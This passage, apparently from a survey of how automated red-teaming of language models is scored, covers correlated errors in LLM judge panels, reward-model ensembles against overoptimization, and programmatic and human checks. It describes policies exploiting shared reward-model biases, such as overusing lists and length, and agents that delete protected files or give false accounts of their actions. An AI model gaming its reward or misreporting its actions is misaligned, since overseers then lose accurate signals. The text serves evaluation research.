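where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models from seven families, the average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

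The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, and when they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

The questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, and many are ambiguous even to people. But the same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8 effective votes, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the models' result. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, which is closer to what a reward model does, Kohli found the nine judges provided only 2.0 effective votes.

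*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a less severe figure for a different panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. It also reports that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

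A panel tuned to avoid misses may also raise many false alarms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its chosen panel misses 16.4% of hazardous replies and flags 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the panels tested. At those rates, a target that fails on 5% of attacks would appear to fail on about 40%. The benchmark therefore grades each system against a fixed reference system and warns against treating the failure rates as precise. This comparison cancels only errors that affect every system equally.

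Giving a judge better information may help more with factual mistakes than adding another judge. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel is likely to accept a false claim unanimously, and sends those cases to be checked against evidence.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have studied reward-model ensembles mainly as a way to stop a policy from exploiting its reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a small reward model that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

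$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda \,\text{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human raters. To imitate disagreement between raters, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped. In best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization, but plain averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty, one-twentieth of what a single reward model required.

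An ensemble should correct for randomly flipped labels, because each member learns somewhat different mistakes from them. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and got weaker results. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and made five reward models from each, which let them compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't.

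On a summarization task, best-of-$n$ sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Using an ensemble of reward models that shared pretraining raised the win rate to 87.3%, and using an ensemble of separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same replies, even when their fine-tuning differed.

Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the problem could not be detected from disagreement among them. The researchers suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way when replies are very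 unlike their training data.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since proved a general version of this result. Suppose each reward model's score is the true reward plus a shared bias $b$ and a random error $e_i$. The average of $n$ models is then

$$\bar r = r^* + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i$$

Averaging 25 independent models shrinks the random part of the error to a fifth of its original size but leaves the shared bias $b$ unchanged. The proof shows that as the number of models $n$ grows, a policy trained on the average approaches the one that $r^* + b$ would produce, and the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Adding models therefore helps only until the shared bias is the main error left.

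Using the lowest reward is safe when training a policy, because a reply has to score well on every reward model. In red-teaming, the same rule has the opposite effect, because the attacker searches for low rewards and needs only one of the five models to wrongly score a reply low. Using the highest reward would make false alarms harder to produce, since all five models would have to score the reply low, but it would also miss more real failures.

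Combining reward models also requires comparable scores. Otherwise, the lowest score might just come from a model that scores every reply to that prompt low. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that pushes the two scores in each comparison to sum to zero. In red-teaming, this could reduce false alarms on prompts where a reward model scores every reply low. But if both replies in a comparison are harmful, the better one may get a positive score, which could hide a real failure.

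### Checks by a program

A program can decide whether an attack succeeded if the failure is an event it can observe. For example, a developer can put a random 32-character string in the target's system prompt and search each reply for it. The target is extremely unlikely to produce the string by chance, so a match shows that the target leaked it, provided the attacker has never seen the string. The tone of the reply doesn't affect the result.

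For an AI agent, the program can compare the test environment before and after the attack to see whether the agent deleted a protected file or sent an email to a forbidden address. This works even if the agent gives a false account of what it did.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* includes another suitable goal, getting the target to write code that uses nonexistent software packages. This is a security risk because a criminal could publish malware under an invented name. A program can check each name against a list of real packages.

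These checks still miss some failures. A search for an exact string won't find it if the target has spelled it backwards or written it in another alphabet. The program can decode common disguises, but not every possible one.

False alarms return when the program checks for something that only sometimes accompanies harm. NVIDIA's malware detector, for example, counted any code as a hit, but the researchers found that the target sometimes refused the dangerous part of a request and wrote code for the rest. They say that deciding how dangerous such a reply is usually takes a security expert. A check can also fail if the attacker can tamper with the test, as in OpenAI's prompt-injection training.

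Many harms have no such observable event. A program can't easily check whether a reply flatters the user, manipulates them, or gives advice that is dangerous for someone with their illness. These harms include the ones a policy and its reward model are most likely to miss together, so programs do little to reduce shared misses.

### Labels from people

People can judge harms that a program can't check. If they label replies the scorer passed as well as those it flagged, their labels can reveal both its misses and its false alarms. The labels need to cover the target's own replies, because the scorer's error rates on another dataset may not apply.

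Estimating precision to within about 5 percentage points takes up to 385 labeled replies. If two raters each spend a minute per reply, the labeling takes about 13 hours of work in total. Specialized subjects take more effort. The NVIDIA researchers would have preferred human evaluation to automatic detectors, but judging their new goals required security expertise.

Human labels also contain errors. Coste and colleagues say raters typically agree on the better of two replies 60–75% of the time. If two raters are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no question and make mistakes independently, they will agree 68% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters is right about 90% of the time, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make.

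To settle disagreements between scorers, Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 replies from the last 50 steps of training. Of the replies that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged, the annotators judged only 13.3% harmful. Most of these disagreements were false alarms by Qwen3Guard, so counting them all as misses by Jev would have greatly exaggerated Jev's errors. Because the audit covered only the end of training, it couldn't show whether Jev's misses became more or less common during training.

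How often people need to relabel depends on what has changed. If only the scorer has changed, the old labels remain useful. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues ran it on their existing 4,324 test items for 14 cents. It made 29 confident misses on the set where the old version had made 30. They also recommend repeating the measurements during training, because a fixed set of replies can't show how a policy will adapt to the new version.

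If the attacker or target has changed, replies labeled earlier may not contain the new failures or the new ways of fooling the scorer. Labeling a small sample at several points in a search is more informative than labeling one large sample at the start. If people confirm 90 of 100 flagged replies early in a run, the 95% interval for precision is about 83% to 94%. If they confirm only 60 of 100 later, precision has clearly fallen, even if the measured success rate has risen. A sudden jump in the attacker's reward and retraining of the target are both good reasons to label more replies.

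### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on false alarms | Effect on misses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for each goal | Reduces credit for the wrong goal, unless a general score can outweigh the rule | Reduces them for listed goals, but ignores other failures | Harms nobody listed, and the judge's own errors |
| A separate scorer for evaluation | Exposes those specific to the search scorer | Exposes some if it also reads passed replies | Errors that both scorers make |
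| Flag if any scorer does | Increases them | Reduces them | Shared misses |
| Flag only if all scorers do | Reduces them | Increases them | Shared false alarms |
| Majority vote | Reduces them if errors are mostly independent | Reduces them if errors are mostly independent | Errors that most scorers share |
| Average of several reward models | Reduces those due to random error | Reduces those due to random error | Shared bias |
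| Check by a program | Nearly eliminates them if the event it checks is the failure itself | Reduces them for observable events, except disguised ones | Harms with no observable event |
| Human labels on the target's replies | Measures them and helps correct the scorer | Does the same if people also read passed replies | Mistakes that raters share, and changes since the last labeling |
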